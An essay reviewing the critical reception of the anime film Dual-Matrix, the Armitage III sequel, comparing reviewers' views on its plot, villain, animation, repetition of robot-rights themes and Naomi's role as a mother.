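*Dual-Matrix* went almost straight to video, so most of its reviewers have been DVD critics, anime specialists and fans. Rotten Tomatoes lists only two reviews by film critics and an audience score of 63% from more than 5,000 ratings. Viewers' comments there range from "Best anime ever" in 2019 to a 5 out of 10 in 2025 from someone who recommends watching *Terminator 2* instead.

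### The first reviews

Anime News Network reviewed the film on 20 May 2002, five weeks before its American release. Bamboo Dong, the reviewer, expects sequels to get worse but places this one "high above" *Poly-Matrix*, mainly because of Naomi's emotional outbursts and the two sides of her character. Dong found the first several minutes extremely confusing and thought a few scenes too close to *The Matrix* (1999). In one of them the picture slows down after Naomi fires, so that viewers can see the air ripple around her bullets while her target leans back to dodge them. Dong suggests this is probably a coincidence, which is generous. (The title, at least, is innocent, because *Poly-Matrix* came out before *The Matrix*.)

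Six weeks later, Brian Camp wrote on IMDb that Naomi was "much less emotional" than before. In the OVA, he says, she joked, cried and searched desperately for answers, and viewers cared about her because she seemed human. In the film, he says, she spends most of her time demonstrating her powers, and action replaces the old questions about identity and the status of androids. He still calls the film an entertaining thriller.

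Camp and Dong were probably paying attention to different scenes. Dong was moved by the quiet scenes with Yoko, while Camp missed the talkative, short-tempered policewoman of the OVA.

Other early reviews were mildly favorable. The website Elvaq gave the film four out of five "briefs" in August 2002 and called it a decent sequel. DVD Talk's reviewer recommended the disc for its pictures and sound but found the story disappointing. Mel Valentin of Movie-Vault.com gave the film 7 out of 10 in 2005. In February of that year, Kramer called it a successful sequel despite its superficiality, though he doubted that the idea could support more films.

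Jeffrey M. Anderson gave the film three stars out of four in a short review for Combustible Celluloid, headed "Robot Rights". Despite the heading, his plot summary mentions illegal robot experiments but not the vote on robot rights. Rotten Tomatoes dates the review to 2009, so he may have written it years after the film's release.

The reviewer at Girls With Guns gave the film three stars, probably in 2004 or soon after, since the review mentions the recent release of *I, Robot*. The reviewer calls the oppressed robots "clumsy social metaphors" but slightly prefers the film to its predecessor because it doesn't get "bogged down in android angst". Camp had regretted the same change two years earlier. The Girls With Guns reviewer could not play two chapters of the disc but doubts that this made much difference.

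The Fandom Post's reviewer gives the content a B+ and praises the way the film balances action with Naomi's motherhood. The site posted the review in 2021, but most of the text probably dates from around the DVD's release, because the reviewer hopes that the film "does well enough" for more to follow, an unlikely hope for a film almost twenty years old. The technical notes were probably changed later, since the reviewer's equipment includes a television and a games console much newer than the DVD.

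Reviewers disagreed even more about the English cast. Dong thought Juliette Lewis was excellent as both fighter and mother, but Camp advised serious fans to choose the Japanese soundtrack. Another IMDb user, writing in July 2004, complained that Lewis mumbles and is flat when she should be expressive. The user thought Ahmed Best was even worse as Mouse, but still recommended the film with subtitles.

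### Plot, villain and computer animation

Several reviewers who enjoyed the film found its plot too convenient. DVD Talk's reviewer saw the kidnapping coming and thought it too neat that a summit on robot rights was due just after Ross had spoken up for robots. The Fandom Post's reviewer asked why Ross takes his daughter to such a dangerous meeting when the wealthy man sending him could have kept her safe, but admitted that the film would have lost much of its third act if she had stayed behind. The Fandom Post and Girls With Guns objected that nobody guards or even works at the giant space elevator during the climax.

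Mardini has few admirers. The Fandom Post's reviewer thinks he lacks the personality to carry the film. The blog *Mum's a robot* says the filmmakers wanted a suave businessman and ended up with a "petty vindictive thug" who is less interesting and less disturbing than Mouse. AstroNerdBoy called the film stunning in 2003 but regretted that an evil corporate head had replaced the governments as the enemy.

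The choice of villain weakens the political story as well as the drama. Mardini, the bill's most prominent opponent, opposes it because he wants slaves, which gives viewers who already sympathize with Naomi no reason to reconsider their views. A more thoughtful opponent could have raised a real worry about giving robots rights, and the bill's supporters would have had to answer it.

Reviewers agree less about how the film looks. DVD Talk's reviewer thought the mix of drawn and computer-generated images was wonderful. Dong liked the speed of a car chase with computer-generated cars but noticed a jolt whenever the picture cut to a hand-drawn face. Schley, reviewing a DVD set released in November 2010, called the computer graphics "pretty awful" and the whole film plasticky.

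In 2012, The Anime Guardians said the animation "looks amazing" and had aged well, apart from a helicopter crashing into a row of windows, though it disliked almost everything else about the film. *Mum's a robot* prefers the film's drawing and lighting to those of the OVA but finds the computer-generated chases blocky even for their time. Schley, The Anime Guardians and Nicole MacLean of THEM Anime Reviews all complain that important action scenes are too dark, a serious fault because action takes up most of the film's second half.

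### The charge of repetition

Schley called *Dual-Matrix* "the sequel no one was really asking for". He objected mainly that it returns to robot rights and the conflict between Earth and Mars without expanding on either. He said it is as long as *Poly-Matrix* but feels shorter and lacks its scale. He considered the set a fairly safe purchase for people who had missed *Poly-Matrix* and advised those who already owned *Poly-Matrix* not to buy it.

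The Anime Guardians called Mardini's scheme "an awful rehash" of the struggle in the OVA and thought the cyberpunk themes had almost disappeared. Cyberpunk is science fiction about advanced technology in a harsh, usually corrupt society, and the blogger argues that cyborgs alone do not make a story cyberpunk. Jonathan Clements and Helen McCarthy made a similar criticism in the third edition of *The Anime Encyclopedia* (2015). They credited the original series with exploring android reproduction and judged the sequel an unsuccessful attempt to revive its ideas.

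*Mum's a robot* makes this case in the most detail, though the blogger enjoyed the film. The blogger thinks it covers no new ethical or philosophical ground and uses the Martian setting, which drove the OVA's plot, only as decoration. The film also borrows from *RoboCop* (1987). Mardini's large robot looks and behaves like that film's enforcement machine, ED-209, and the security robots in his building repeat ED-209's warning that an intruder has twenty seconds to comply. Overall, the blogger rates the film "just okay".

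The charge of repetition is only partly fair. The OVA already has anti-robot riots and a secret bargain between governments, but the film adds a vote on a rights bill and a Martian leader who wants it to pass. The critics' complaint that the film doesn't develop its ideas is more justified. The film sets up a vote on the legal status of robots, then drops the subject for a long rescue.

### What a family adds

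The film's defenders usually compare it with two better-known films about artificial people. *Blade Runner* follows a detective who hunts androids, and *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) follows Motoko Kusanagi, a security officer with an entirely artificial body. The comparison had already hurt the OVA, which came out in the same year as *Ghost in the Shell*. *Get your ass to Mars* says the OVA was bound to fall slightly short of a film with a bigger budget and a more famous director.

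MacLean thought family relationships set *Dual-Matrix* apart from both films. She liked its questions about whether androids could love, form families and have children, and its portrayal of Naomi as both a powerful machine and a protective mother. But she found the pacing slow at times and the comic relief badly integrated, and thought the film relied too much on familiar conventions to become a classic.

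A viewer on IMDb reached a similar conclusion in January 2008 without having seen the earlier story. The viewer preferred the film to *I, Robot*, partly because its main android can bear a child, and found it more personal than *Ghost in the Shell* because it concentrates on a family of three. They also admired how the political intrigue causes the family's troubles. Their one complaint was that the film never properly explains something that also puzzles the villain, presumably how a Third conceives.

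Prince Planet Movies gave the film its most enthusiastic recent review, calling it "top-tier cyberpunk anime" in January 2026. The blogger compares what three heroines know about themselves. Rachael in *Blade Runner* does not know she is an android, because she has someone else's childhood memories. Motoko has her own human memories but must wonder whether they are enough to make her fully human. Naomi knows she is a robot and feels that she is also a woman. The blogger says a male hero could not take Naomi's place, because being a mother is central to the story and her marriage to Ross motivates everything they both do.

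Some of this praise belongs to the OVA, where Naomi already knew what she was, loved Ross and became pregnant. The sequel adds her life afterwards, when she has a home to leave and a daughter who can be frightened of her. In 2002, this distinguished it from *Blade Runner*. The difference is smaller now because the plot of *Blade Runner 2049* (2017) also depends on an android having had a child, although that film is about searching for the child, not raising one.

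The Anime Guardians dislikes the film for having parents as its heroes, which Prince Planet Movies admires. The blogger argues that anime makers prefer teenagers because they are unpredictable and free of adult responsibilities, and writes, "Parents just don't make for good action stars." Naomi's and Ross's hardest decisions all come from their responsibilities, though the blogger may be right about the action. Without Yoko, Ross would have had little reason to abstain, and Naomi would have had much less to lose by going to Earth.

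Critics and defenders are mostly judging different parts of the film. Critics are right that it adds little to the argument about robot rights after introducing the bill, but Yoko does give it a subject that the OVA reached only in its closing minutes, as defenders point out.

### Watching it with and without the original

*Mum's a robot* suggests that the disappointment comes from comparison. The blogger would happily call *Dual-Matrix* a standard action movie if it stood alone, but its emotional depth depends on what viewers already know about Naomi and Ross. For example, a newcomer would not understand why Ross fears being recognized on Earth.

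The few reviews by newcomers do not clearly show that they liked the film more than fans did, as they should have if comparison with the original were the main problem. The IMDb viewer of 2008 loved it, and DVD Talk's reviewer called it a good stand-alone movie after catching up with the booklet in the case. But Heroic Cinema's reviewer, who also had not seen the original, wrote one of the harshest reviews, giving the film 4 out of 10, complaining of bland character designs and calling the plot a collection of "every sci-fi robot android replicant cliché imaginable".

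People who knew the earlier story were just as divided. Dong and the Girls With Guns reviewer preferred the sequel, and Rirath.com's reviewer, writing on IMDb in 2003, thought it was almost as much fun as the original. Schley and The Anime Guardians thought it was much worse. Prince Planet Movies, which admires the film, says viewers need to see *Poly-Matrix* first, but Anderson and Dong think newcomers can follow the sequel without it.

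Knowing the original seems to affect reviewers' reasons more than their verdicts. Those who know it complain about lost themes and a diminished Naomi, while newcomers complain about coincidences and clichés. The verdicts probably depend more on what reviewers wanted from the film. Camp wanted questions about identity and Girls With Guns wanted fights, so they could agree about what the film had become but disagree about whether it was an improvement.

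### Scholars, Japan and a metal album

Scholars have written very little about the film. Sato's *How Information Technology Has (Not) Changed Feminism and Japanism* (2004) examines female cyborgs in Japanese cyberpunk, including those in *Ghost in the Shell* and *Bubblegum Crisis*, but never mentions Armitage. SF Encyclopedia discusses the OVA at some length but gives the sequel a single clause, about the family's involvement in the fight for robot equality.

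Japanese reviews are also hard to find. The database allcinema lists a set containing both films but gives no verdict. Its description advertises the adventures of a beautiful girl detective and doesn't mention the rights vote or that the detective is now a mother.

The series as a whole has had more influence than *Dual-Matrix*. Schley recalls that *Armitage III* was once so closely identified with anime that MTV used it in a challenge on the reality show *Road Rules*. In 2021 the metal band Beast in Black released *Dark Connection*, a cyberpunk-themed album. In Everblack's *Anton Kabanen from BEAST IN BLACK talks ‘Dark Connection’*, Kabanen, the band's guitarist, says that "Highway to Mars" and "Moonlight Rendezvous" draw on the world of the *Armitage III* series and partly on *Blade Runner*. According to Tuonela Magazine's album review, *Beast In Black*, the voice-over in "Moonlight Rendezvous"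 comes from *Armitage III*. Neither Kabanen nor the reviewer mentions *Dual-Matrix*.
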